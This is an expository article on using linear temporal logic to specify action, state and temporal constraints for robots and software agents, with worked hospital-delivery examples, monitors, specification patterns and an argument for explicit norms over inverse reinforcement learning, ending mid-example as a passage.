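# Specifying agent behaviour with action, state and temporal constraints in linear temporal logic

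## Trajectories, rewards and linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as that a condition must always hold or that one event must happen before another. Computer scientists developed it to check programs, and researchers in robotics and machine learning now also use it to specify how an agent should behave. An agent is any robot or program that chooses one action after another to carry out a task. Machine learning researchers more commonly specify behaviour with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible.

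The logic is useful because many ordinary instructions concern the route as well as the destination. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues give the example of telling a wheeled robot to "go to the living room but avoid the kitchen", where it might scuff the floor. A robot that drives through the kitchen and one that drives around it finish in the same place, so a goal state (a description of the desired end result) cannot distinguish them. A fixed list of movements could distinguish them, but it would work for only one floor plan. Redefining the robot's state to include everywhere it has been would make "in the living room, never having crossed the kitchen" a goal state, but Gopalan and colleagues reject this because it makes the planning problem intractable. Another of their examples, telling a robot to watch the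 sink and clean any dirty dishes it sees, has no final state to aim for.

### From trajectory to trace

The standard model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

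A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that may depend on the whole history so far. Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … Both the transitions and the policy can be random, so a policy generally determines a probability distribution over trajectories rather than a single trajectory.

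Trajectories hold far more detail than an instruction needs. The robot's state may include its coordinates, wheel speeds and battery level, whereas the instruction mentions two rooms. Atomic propositions connect states to instructions. Each is a named yes-or-no fact about one step, such as *kitchen* for "the robot is in the kitchen". A labelling function L takes a state and returns the set of atomic propositions true in it. Applying L to every state converts the trajectory into a trace, L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), and so on.

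*Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens the labelling function to a set of event detectors on the robot. In the test environments of *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026), the detectors for moving robots compare the robot's position with coloured regions on the ground, and those for a robot arm use contact information. Detectors can also cover actions. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define L over whole transitions (state, action, next state), so "the agent issues a refund" can be a proposition just as "the agent is in ward B" can. A formula is evaluated only on the trace. If no detector registers wet floors, no formula can refer to them, and if the kitchen detector misfires, even a correctly written formula is checked against the wrong facts.

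Two runs through a small flat will serve as examples from here on, with *kitchen* and *living* as the propositions. The robot starts in the hall. On the kitchen run it cuts through the kitchen, and on the corridor run it goes round by a corridor and a study. With ∅ for a step at which neither proposition is true, and with the robot staying put once it arrives, the traces are:

- kitchen run: ∅, {*kitchen*}, {*living*}, {*living*}, …
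- corridor run: ∅, ∅, ∅, {*living*}, {*living*}, …

### The operators

The grammar of LTL fits on one line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any atomic proposition, ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". The temporal operators are X ("next") and U ("until"). The other operators are abbreviations. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are defined from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way. "Eventually" is F φ = true U φ, "always" is G φ = ¬F ¬φ, and "weak until" is φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. Many papers write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

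A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at step 0. An atomic proposition is true at a step if it belongs to the set at that step. The table gives the condition for each temporal operator.

| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ, next | φ is true at the following step | X *kitchen* holds on the kitchen run: step 1 is in the kitchen |
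| F φ, eventually | φ is true at this step or some later one | F *living* holds on both runs |
| G φ, always | φ is true at this step and every later one | G ¬*kitchen* holds on the corridor run and fails on the kitchen run |
| φ U ψ, until | ψ is true at this step or some later one, and φ is true at every step before that | ¬*kitchen* U *living* holds on the corridor run and fails on the kitchen run |
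| φ W ψ, weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true from this step on for ever | ¬*kitchen* W *dry* holds on the corridor run even if the kitchen floor never dries; ¬*kitchen* U *dry* then fails |

With these operators, the instruction about the living room has at least two translations. F *living* ∧ G ¬*kitchen* requires the robot to reach the living room and never enter the kitchen. ¬*kitchen* U *living* also requires it to reach the living room, but bars it from the kitchen only until it arrives. The English sentence doesn't specify which is meant, so whoever writes the formula has to choose.

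The order of the symbols matters. G ¬*red* means "never in the red room", while ¬G *red* means "not always in the red room", which is a much weaker constraint. The two are easy to confuse. Gopalan and colleagues' table of examples pairs "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room" with F *blue* ∧ ¬G *red*. Read as ordinary LTL, the second half adds no constraint, because a robot that reaches the blue room is then outside the red one. The correct formula is F *blue* ∧ G ¬*red*.

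Short formulas go a long way. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, write out several textbook problems from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error:

- getting a car to the top of a hill is F *top*;
- balancing a pole on a cart is G ¬*dropped*;
- a taxi job, where the driver collects a passenger and then delivers them, is F(*collected* ∧ F *delivered*);
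- swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G *upright*, "from some point on, always upright".

Swapping the two operators in the last formula gives G F *upright*, which requires only that the pendulum keep returning upright, however often it falls. The instruction about the sink is close to G(*dirty* → F *clean*), which means that whenever there is a dirty dish, a clean-up eventually follows.

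### Runs that end

All of this assumes that the trace is infinite. That suits an operating system or a patrol robot, but most tasks end. *Time to Reason* (2026) notes that finite traces are more natural for planning and process mining (the study of event logs from business processes). De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) examined the logic in this setting in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The finite-trace version, LTLf, keeps the same grammar but changes what formulas mean, especially in two places.

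The next operator, X, behaves differently on finite traces because they have a last step. X φ requires a next step where φ holds, so it is false at the last step whatever φ is. This means that ¬X φ and X ¬φ, which are equivalent on infinite traces, differ at the last step of a finite trace, where ¬X φ is true and X ¬φ is false. A separate "weak next" operator counts as true when no next step exists.

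Finite and infinite traces also differ in how they treat repetition. On an infinite trace, G F *dock* requires a robot to return to its charging dock infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires only that the robot be in the dock when the run stops. The last step has no later step, so *dock* must hold there, and if it does, every earlier step has a visit ahead of it. F G *dock* means the same thing on a finite trace. A patrol formula copied from an infinite-trace textbook into a finite-trace tool therefore doesn't require the robot to patrol. Formulas of the form G(*dirty* → F *clean*) still work on finite traces, where they require each dirty dish to be cleaned before the run ends.

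De Giacomo and Vardi's paper gives a simple translation from the finite-trace version to the infinite-trace one. It adds a proposition *tail* that is true throughout the real run and false forever afterwards, and requires every "next" and every "until" to be fulfilled while *tail* is still true. Tools for LTL can then answer questions about finite traces.

### Safety and liveness

Only some requirements can be seen to fail after finitely many steps. Safety properties, which require that something bad never happen, are among them. Any trace that violates a safety property has a finite opening after which nothing the agent does can satisfy the property. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) uses the usual term for this opening, a bad prefix. For example, ∅, {*kitchen*} is a bad prefix for G ¬*kitchen*.

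A liveness property requires that something good happen at some point, and no finite prefix of a trace can permanently violate it. For example, however long a robot has stayed in the hall, it can still satisfy F *living* by reaching the living room. On an infinite trace, G F *dock* requires the robot to keep returning to the dock forever, so no finite number of visits can prove that the property holds.

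Most instructions combine safety and liveness. For example, ¬*kitchen* U *living* is equivalent to (¬*kitchen* W *living*) ∧ F *living*. The first conjunct is a safety property (no kitchen before the living room), and the second is a liveness property (eventually reach the living room). Every property of infinite traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach the living room within ten steps" is a safety property because any violation is certain after ten steps.

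The distinction matters when supervising an agent. A monitor, a finite-state machine that reads the trace as it unfolds, can raise an alarm as soon as the robot enters the kitchen. It cannot raise one for a robot that is merely late unless the specification includes a deadline or the run ends. De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is not quite the right word on finite traces, because every formula is either true or false by the last step.

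### Accepting trajectories and scoring them

A trajectory either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, so *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) treats a formula as a function from trajectories to 0 and 1. Policies can be graded more finely, by their probability of satisfying the formula, and the best policy maximises this probability.

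A reward function grades each trajectory by adding up what the agent earned along the way:

Return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

R is the reward for one transition, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

In the flat, suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for arriving in the living room, −c for entering the kitchen and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. On the kitchen run it receives −c on its first move and 1 on its second, for a return of 0.9 − c. On the corridor run it receives 1 on its third move, for a return of 0.81. A robot that maximises return therefore avoids the kitchen only if c is more than 0.09, and if c is 0.05 it goes through the kitchen. The formula ¬*kitchen* U *living* rules out the kitchen run however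 much time the short cut saves. But a run that avoids the kitchen satisfies the formula whether it reaches the living room in three steps or three hundred, while the discounted sum is higher for the quicker run. Each formalism leaves some preferences a person might have impossible to express, and those preferences are different for the two.

The R in the sum is a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition and not on the earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows it to depend on the state, the action and the next state. Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning and are often accompanied by the "reward hypothesis", the view that maximising a sum of such rewards can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes.

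A reward machine relaxes the restriction. It is a finite-state machine that updates its state based on the propositions true at each step and gives a reward that depends on that state. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' coffee delivery example, the machine moves to its second state when the agent picks up the coffee, and reaching the office gives a reward only in that state. The reward now depends on the past, but only through the machine's state, so an agent that tracks both the environment and the machine faces an ordinary MDP again.

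A program can fit R to human evidence, such as demonstrations or judgements about which of two attempts is better, so that people do not have to write it by hand. The result is called a learned reward function. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot learning to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define. One method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers from a demonstrator's behaviour which reward function the demonstrator is maximising. Several reward functions often explain the same behaviour equally well, so IRL usually identifies a class of them.

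### Origins and later use

Pnueli (1977) used an early form of LTL in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* to verify programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and so have no final output to check. It was a fragment of an existing logic of tense, with F and G but not yet X or U, and could express requirements like G(*request* → F *grant*), that the system eventually grants every request. The paper mentions in passing that the same framework covers programs that drive robots. Roboticists were using LTL by the end of the 2000s, and Gopalan and colleagues credit Hadas Kress-Gazit and co-workers with first translating a restricted form of English into LTL for robots. Littman and colleagues then adapted LTL for agents that learn, arguing that designers often have to retune rewards when the environment changes, whereas a formula can stay the same. In recent work, Richens and colleagues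 at Google DeepMind state agents' goals in LTL to prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Guo and colleagues' benchmark, also recent, has 19 variants of its navigation and manipulation environments and tests whether trained agents can follow formulas they have not seen before.

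## How an instruction becomes action, state and temporal constraints

Suppose a hospital expert tells a delivery robot: "Take the sample to the lab. Never use the public lift, keep the box cold, and disinfect after ward A before entering ward B." Whoever writes this in LTL must first choose the atomic propositions, then the operators that connect them.

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, sort the propositions a robot's mission needs into three groups: where the robot is, which conditions hold around it, and which actions it is performing. The hospital instruction uses all three. The locations are *in_A*, *in_B* and *at_lab*, the condition is *cold*, and the actions are *public_lift* (riding the public lift) and *disinfect*. Four formulas then cover the instruction:

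- G ¬*public_lift* is an action constraint, a rule on which actions the agent may take. Such a rule can depend on present conditions. For example, G(*visiting_hours* → ¬*public_lift*) would ban the lift only during visiting hours.
- G *cold* is a state constraint, a rule on which conditions must hold or be absent at every step. The agent doesn't fully control these conditions. If a nurse leaves the lid open and the box warms up, the run violates the constraint even though the robot did nothing wrong.
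- G(*in_A* → (¬*in_B* W *disinfect*)) is a temporal constraint, a rule on the order or recurrence of events.
- F *at_lab* is the goal. A robot that stays parked with a cold box satisfies the other three formulas, so without a goal it would never need to move.

The temporal constraint, called the ward rule from here on, takes three steps to build. "Stay out of ward B until you have disinfected" is ¬*in_B* W *disinfect*. This applies from the start of the run, so it would restrict even a robot that has never been in ward A. Adding the condition that the robot is in ward A gives *in_A* → (¬*in_B* W *disinfect*). A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0, so this version restricts the robot only if it starts in ward A. Putting G in front gives G(*in_A* → (¬*in_B* W *disinfect*)), which applies the rule at every step, so each visit to ward A triggers the restriction again.

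The goal formula F *at_lab* captures less than the instruction, because a robot that reaches the lab without the sample satisfies it. Richens and colleagues define goals over state-action pairs, which would allow a proposition like "the robot is in the lab and hands over the sample", but the simpler formula is enough for this example.

### Checking four runs

Deliveries end, so the finite-trace version of the logic applies. Here are four possible runs:

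- Run 1: {*in_A*, *cold*}, {*disinfect*, *cold*}, {*in_B*, *cold*}, {*at_lab*, *cold*}
- Run 2: {*in_A*, *cold*}, {*in_B*, *cold*}, {*disinfect*, *cold*}, {*at_lab*, *cold*}
- Run 3: {*in_A*, *cold*}, {*public_lift*, *cold*}, {*at_lab*, *cold*}
- Run 4: {*in_A*, *cold*}, {*disinfect*, *cold*}, {*in_B*}, {*cold*}

| | G ¬*public_lift* | G *cold* | G(*in_A* → (¬*in_B* W *disinfect*)) | F *at_lab* |
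|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Run 2 | holds | holds | fails at step 1 | holds |
| Run 3 | fails at step 1 | holds | holds | holds |
| Run 4 | holds | fails at step 2 | holds | fails |

Run 3 satisfies the ward rule without disinfecting, because the robot never enters ward B. In run 4 the box warms up in ward B, and cooling it afterwards doesn't undo the violation. The run then ends in a corridor, before the robot reaches the lab.

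Runs 1 and 2 contain the same four steps, with the middle two swapped. A checker that judged each step separately would give both runs the same verdict, so it could not enforce the ward rule. The step {*in_B*, *cold*} is acceptable in run 1 but a violation in run 2, and the only difference is what happened before it. The lift ban and the cold-box rule are simpler because a checker only has to test whether the current step contains *public_lift* or *cold*, respectively.

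One way to supply the missing memory is to add it to the trace as another proposition. Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, do this in a system that turns English commands into robot controllers. For "Go to the hallway", the system creates a proposition *mem* that is false at first and obeys

G(X *mem* ↔ (*mem* ∨ X *hallway*)).

So *mem* becomes true when the robot enters the hallway and stays true from then on, which makes "has visited the hallway" a fact about the present step. Disinfecting lifts the ward rule's restriction, so that rule needs a memory that can also be cleared, which a monitor provides.

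### Building the monitor

A monitor can be derived from a formula by repeatedly asking what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) calls this operation progression. It takes a formula and the propositions true at the present step, and returns the formula that must hold from the next step on. For the ward rule, it relies on two equivalences:

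- G φ = φ ∧ X G φ
- φ W ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ W ψ))

On a finite run, X here is the "weak next" operator.

Let R stand for the whole ward rule and D for the part inside it, ¬*in_B* W *disinfect*. At the start, the run has to satisfy R. While the robot is outside ward A, *in_A* is false and only R remains to be satisfied. When the robot is in ward A and not disinfecting, D must hold as well, so R ∧ D remains. From there, disinfecting satisfies D and leaves R, while being in ward B without disinfecting makes D permanently false. Any other step leaves R ∧ D. The remaining requirement is therefore always R, R ∧ D or false, and these are the monitor's three states. The table assumes that the two wards don't overlap.

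| State | Remaining formula | Robot disinfects | In ward B, not disinfecting | In ward A, not disinfecting | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | R | clear | clear | must disinfect | clear |
| must disinfect | R ∧ D | clear | violated | must disinfect | must disinfect |
| violated | false | violated | violated | violated | violated |

In run 1, the monitor starts in "clear", moves to "must disinfect" when the robot is in ward A, returns to "clear" when the robot disinfects, and stays there. In run 2, it moves from "must disinfect" to "violated" as soon as the robot enters ward B, and stays there even after the robot disinfects.

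The monitors for the lift ban and the cold-box rule each have two states, "clear" and "violated". The goal's monitor has the states "not yet" and "done", neither of which is a violation. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) uses the term co-safe for formulas like F *at_lab*, where every satisfying run has a finite "good prefix" that guarantees the formula holds however the run continues. The monitor can therefore confirm success as soon as the robot reaches the lab.

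As with a reward machine, an agent in training can track the monitor's state and so learn rules that depend on the past.

### What "before" and "until" leave open

The expert's sentence doesn't specify whether the robot must disinfect if it never goes to ward B. The formula uses weak until (W), which doesn't require it to. Replacing W with strong until (U) would make run 3 fail, because U requires *disinfect* to become true at some point.

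The monitor has the same states and transitions for both versions, but a run may end in "must disinfect" only with the weak until. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of test at the end of a run. Its monitor checks each action a language model proposes for a robot, and lets the model stop only if the monitor is in a state where stopping is acceptable. In one example, a rule requires anyone who passes through a hallway to visit a statue later. A robot delivering a book has passed through the hallway, so the monitor rejects its attempt to stop until it has been to the statue.

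Some uses of "until" clearly call for the strong version. *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications* (Patel, Pavlick and Tellex, 2020) gives the instruction "go around the lake and then travel north until the intersection", and anyone who says this expects the traveller to reach the intersection. An example task in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) requires an agent that enters region B to eventually reach region C while avoiding region D. The formula, G(*B* → (¬*D* U *C*)), has the shape of the ward rule with a strong until, which the word "eventually" justifies.

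Prohibitions are less clear, and researchers translate them inconsistently. Yang and colleagues translate "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with a strong until, so a robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone violates the rule. Elsewhere in the same paper, they translate "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf" with a weak until. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use a strong until for an instruction that a robot, once at street 5, must avoid a parking lot "until you reach house 4". Under their formula, a robot that passes street 5 must eventually go to house 4, even if it never goes near the parking lot, which is probably not how most people would understand the instruction.

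Only the expert can decide which operator the ward rule needs. The weak until fits if the purpose is to protect the patients in ward B. The strong until is better if the hospital also wants the robot clean for whoever handles it next.

After one disinfection, the formula allows the robot to visit ward B any number of times until it returns to ward A. The instruction could also be read in two other ways.

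The expert might want a single disinfection to cover the rest of the shift. The formula ¬*in_A* W (*in_A* ∧ (¬*in_B* W *disinfect*)) expresses this by applying the restriction only once, starting at the first visit to ward A. A robot that goes to ward A, disinfects, visits ward B, goes back to ward A and then enters ward B again satisfies this version but violates the original.

Or the expert might want a fresh disinfection before every visit to ward B. In that case, leaving ward B has to trigger the restriction too, which takes an additional formula:

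G((*in_B* ∧ X ¬*in_B*) → X(¬*in_B* W *disinfect*))

The expression *in_B* ∧ X ¬*in_B* is true at the last step of a visit to ward B. A robot that goes from ward A to disinfection, then to ward B, the corridor and back to ward B satisfies the original rule but violates this one.

**Attempted or completed actions.** The proposition *disinfect* might become true when the robot starts its disinfection routine, even with an empty tank, or only when the routine finishes successfully. Every completed action is also an attempted one, so counting attempts makes *disinfect* true more often and the ward rule easier to satisfy. But counting attempts makes the lift ban stricter, because *public_lift* then becomes true when the robot presses the call button, even if it never rides. An expert who wants both rules to be cautious would count attempts for the lift and completions for disinfecting.

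A proposition can also represent an action's usual result instead of the action itself. Yang and colleagues translate "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book" using a proposition that means the coffee machine is on. If somebody else has left the machine on, the robot can pick up the book straight away.

**What "keep" means.** G *cold* requires the box to be cold from the first step, even before the sample is in it. G(*carrying_sample* → *cold*) would be closer to what the expert needs. "Keep" can also allow lapses. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) describes a robot that must work out its own location. The task could require the robot to know its location permanently from some point on, or only to regain that knowledge periodically. The same choice arises for a box that warms a little each time somebody opens it.

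Menghi and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur. Two of them independently read 436 robot requirements, nearly all from existing applications, and tried to express each one with standard patterns. They could not express 66, and at least one reader marked another 102 as ambiguous. Both readers thought the remaining 268 were clear, but they chose the same patterns for only 112 of them. Different patterns can sometimes amount to the same formula, so the other 156 may overstate the disagreements about meaning. Even so, two specialists who had helped write the catalogue of patterns agreed poorly on requirements that both thought were clear.

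### Specification patterns

LTL formulas quickly become hard to write. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. The LTL formula for this requirement contains five nested until operators. The paper provides a catalogue of templates for common requirements, which people can fill in without working out the logic each time. Menghi and colleagues later compiled a catalogue of 22 patterns for mobile robots from 245 requirements they found in robotics papers.

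The table lists the most useful patterns. Where the two catalogues have different names for the same formula, it gives both.

| Pattern | Formula | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence, or global avoidance | G ¬p | Never use the public lift |
| Universality | G p | Keep the box cold |
| Existence, or visit | F p | Reach the lab |
| Response, or delayed reaction | G(p → F q) | After any alarm, return to the dock at some point |
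| Prompt reaction | G(p → X q) | After any alarm, stop at the next step |
| Precedence | ¬p W q | Don't enter the lab before signing in |
| Absence after q until r | G((q ∧ ¬r) → (¬p W r)) | After ward A, stay out of ward B until disinfected |
| Sequenced visit | F(p ∧ F q) | Visit the pharmacy, and visit the lab after that |
| Ordered visit | F(p ∧ F q) ∧ (¬q U p) | The same, with no visit to the lab before the pharmacy |

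The ward rule is an instance of "absence after q until r". The template has an extra ¬r, which makes no difference because ¬*in_B* W *disinfect* is already true at any step where the robot disinfects.

Dwyer and colleagues call the "after q until r" part a scope, meaning the stretch of a run over which a requirement applies. Choosing the wrong scope can make a rule miss violations. Their "between q and r" scope sounds almost the same as "after q until r", but it applies only if r eventually happens. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the online list of their templates, gives absence with this scope as G((q ∧ ¬r ∧ F r) → (¬p U r)). With this scope, the ward rule would catch a robot that goes from ward A to ward B and disinfects afterwards, but not one that never disinfects. *Property Specification Pattern Notes*, a companion page, points out that this template doesn't require the closing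 event to occur.

Precedence has a similar problem. The online list gives it as ¬p W q, which allows p and q to happen at the same step. Dwyer and colleagues' paper has a stricter version, F p → (¬p U (q ∧ ¬p)), in which q must come first. The ward rule follows the looser form, so a robot that disinfects at the same step as it enters ward B complies. If the expert wants the robot clean before it enters, the inner part should be ¬*in_B* W (*disinfect* ∧ ¬*in_B*). Menghi and colleagues' closest equivalent to precedence, past avoidance, uses a strong until, so moving from one catalogue to the other can add an unintended requirement.

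The two propositions are also easy to reverse. Yang and colleagues give their language model example translations to imitate, and one pairs "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that forbids picking up A until the robot is at B. The correct formula forbids going to B until the robot has picked up A.

Menghi and colleagues use ordered visits to show how an expert can write an incorrect formula. Someone who wants a robot to visit the kitchen and then the office might write F(*kitchen* ∧ F *office*). A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula, because it visits the office after the kitchen. Adding ¬*office* U *kitchen* rules out visiting the office before the kitchen. The combined formula still allows the robot to enter the kitchen several times before the office, which the strict ordered visit pattern forbids.

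A few patterns seem to cover most of the specifications people write. Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering hardware, communication protocols and other systems, and matched 511 of them (92%) to a pattern. Response, universality and absence made up about 80% of the collection. Only nine specifications had the form of the ward rule. Menghi and colleagues also report 92% coverage (1,154 of 1,251 formulas), mostly from robot applications. Both figures are somewhat generous because each group added patterns or variants after seeing specifications that didn't fit, then counted those specifications as matches. Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students also supplied more than half of the 555 specifications.

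Some of the formulas that Menghi and colleagues collected use operators that refer to the past, which LTL as defined here doesn't have. The ward rule can be stated naturally with such an operator, as "whenever the robot is in ward B, it has disinfected since it was last in ward A." Menghi and colleagues could rewrite 129 of the 155 formulas of this kind as instances of their forward-looking patterns.

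### When each step is an event

So far, each step of a trace has described a moment when several propositions can be true. It is often more natural to record a software agent's behaviour as a log in which each step is one event. A typical event is a tool call, in which the agent asks another program to do something, such as look up an account or send a payment. The same operators apply to these logs. For example, "Verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund" is written ¬*refund* W *verify*, and a monitor can check it by reading the log one call at a time.

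Dwyer and colleagues describe how requirements change between the two kinds of trace. In an event log, no two events coincide, so a requirement doesn't need to cover disinfecting and entering ward B at the same step. But the log records only changes in a lasting condition such as *cold*, with one event when the box warms up and another when it cools down. "Keep the box cold" therefore becomes G ¬*box_warms*, with the assumption that the box was cold at the start.

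The rule's meaning also depends on which event triggers it. Suppose the log records entering and leaving a ward, and the ward rule becomes G(*enter_A* → (¬*enter_B* W *disinfect*)). A robot that enters ward A, disinfects halfway through its visit, leaves and goes to ward B satisfies this rule, although it may have been contaminated after disinfecting. The original formula rejects that run because *in_A* is still true after the disinfection and triggers the restriction again. Using *leave_A* as the trigger restores the intended meaning.

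A specification can combine the two kinds of description. Chechik and Păun's *Events in Property Patterns* (1999) extends Dwyer and colleagues' patterns with events, defined as changes in the values of variables. For example, the LTL formula *in_A* ∧ X ¬*in_A* describes leaving ward A.

This helps with counting. To say that a robot may visit the ward at most twice, Menghi and colleagues' template gives ¬F(p ∧ X F(p ∧ X F p)), which forbids p from being true at three different steps. A robot that makes a single visit lasting three steps violates it. The template in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* counts transitions into the ward instead, so each visit can last as long as necessary:

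¬p W (p W (¬p W (p W G ¬p)))

In an event log, where *enter_ward* occurs once per visit, the simpler template gives the right count.

When a formula is checked against logs, it also matters which customer, file or patient each event concerns. With propositions that don't identify the customer, ¬*refund* W *verify* allows an agent to verify one customer and then refund another. The usual solution is to write a separate copy of the formula for each customer, with its own propositions. For example, Dwyer and colleagues' collection includes the rule that every server that requests registration eventually gets it, with a note that the formula is repeated for each server in the model.

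### Instructions alongside rules that cannot be broken

The four hospital formulas can be joined with "and" into a single specification, but this treats them all alike. The delivery is a task for this afternoon, while the lift ban, the cold-box rule and the ward rule presumably apply to every delivery. The robot may also already have other work to do. *Giving Instructions in Linear Temporal Logic* (Gutierrez, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) develops a formal account of this situation.

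In this model, an instruction is an LTL formula that the agent is asked to make true through its actions. The agent also has background safety requirements, also written in LTL, which it can never break or change. Actions have costs, and the agent must stay within a budget. For the hospital robot, F *at_lab* would be the instruction, the other three formulas would be the background requirements, and the battery could set the budget.

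The instruction still has several possible meanings, because it may conflict with what the agent is already doing. Gutierrez and colleagues define a range of readings, from the mildest, where the agent takes on the new task only if everything else can stay as it was, to the strongest, which means "drop everything and get this done". Suppose the robot is carrying clean linen to another floor when the request about the sample arrives. Under the mildest reading, it accepts only if the linen delivery can go ahead unchanged, while under the strongest it abandons the linen. It may not use the public lift under either reading, however urgent the sample is. Gutierrez and colleagues give each reading a precise semantics, based on what must be true before and after the instruction, and study how hard it is to compute whether an agent can comply.

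Fixed requirements can make an instruction impossible to carry out. Lignos and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. A specification is unsatisfiable if the robot would fail whatever happened around it, as when only the public lift goes to the lab's floor. It is unrealizable if some possible event would make the robot fail, such as the staff lift breaking down. Their own hospital example includes both kinds. A robot told to carry meals to all patient rooms and stay out of public rooms cannot reach some of the patients, because the central hallway is a public room. A robot told "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" cannot do both once the person walks into the kitchen. Their system traces each failure to the sentences that cause it, so the user can decide which one to change.

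*Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2022) gives agents rights as well as duties. A right is a task that the agent may choose to carry out, such as recharging its battery, and the agent must perform its duties in a way that keeps this option open. In *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) consider several agents, each with an LTL goal and assumptions about how the others will behave. For example, a hospital robot might rely on a second robot to bring the sample out of ward A, and would then never need to enter the ward or disinfect afterwards.

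## The case for writing norms as explicit constraints

The ward rule is a norm, a rule of conduct that states what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden under given conditions. People can write norms down for an agent, or the agent can learn them from human behaviour. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue for writing them down. They were responding to a suggestion by Stuart Russell and co-authors that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers rewards from behaviour, could teach AI systems to behave as people wish.

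Arnold and colleagues begin with how people judge each other's actions. People consider the action itself, as well as what the person intended, what reasons they had, which norms applied and what they would have done in other circumstances. Someone who opens a fire hydrant may be fighting a fire or cooling off children in a heat wave, and either may conflict with water restrictions during a drought. An agent that works among people will face the same questions. Arnold and colleagues conclude that it needs norms it can state, so that it can explain itself, accept correction and act well in new situations.

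A robot standing in a queue could explain its behaviour by describing what it has learned about how people queue, by giving its reason (it needs a ticket) or by citing the norm (this is how queues work). Imitation alone supports only the first explanation. Imitation can also miss what different actions have in common. When a patient is in pain, one person calls a nurse and another sits and holds the patient's hand. The actions look different, but both follow the norm of attending to someone in pain.

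Stating a norm explicitly lets people test an explanation that cites it. Suppose the planner for the robot in the flat picks the highest-return run that satisfies ¬*kitchen* U *living*, and the reward has no kitchen penalty. The planner picks the corridor run, but without the formula it would pick the quicker kitchen run. The explanation "I went round because of the rule about the kitchen" is therefore true, and anyone can check it by deleting the rule and planning again. A handwritten reward with a separate kitchen penalty would allow the same test, but a neural network fitted to demonstrations usually has no separate kitchen term to delete.

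If a robot has the wrong explicit rule, its owner can change the rule, whereas changing a learned reward function usually means collecting new demonstrations and retraining. Arnold and colleagues also want correction to be possible while the agent is acting, before a mistake gets worse.

Arnold and colleagues argue that some lessons are too dangerous to learn by experience. An agent shouldn't have to stab anyone to find out that stabbing is wrong. IRL avoids this trial and error, but the learner can't control which situations its demonstrators encounter, so it may have no evidence about the most important ones. G ¬*stab* applies in every situation, including those nobody has demonstrated. Writing the norm solves only part of the problem, because the robot still needs a detector that recognises stabbing in unfamiliar settings. Arnold and colleagues also acknowledge that IRL generalises well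 to unseen states.

### Learning from a shoplifter

Arnold and colleagues use an imaginary shop to show how inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) copies bad conduct. An agent with 50 dollars can pick up a trinket, put it down, buy it or leave. The trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. The agent loses 0.1 for every step it takes in the shop and 100 if it is caught leaving without paying.

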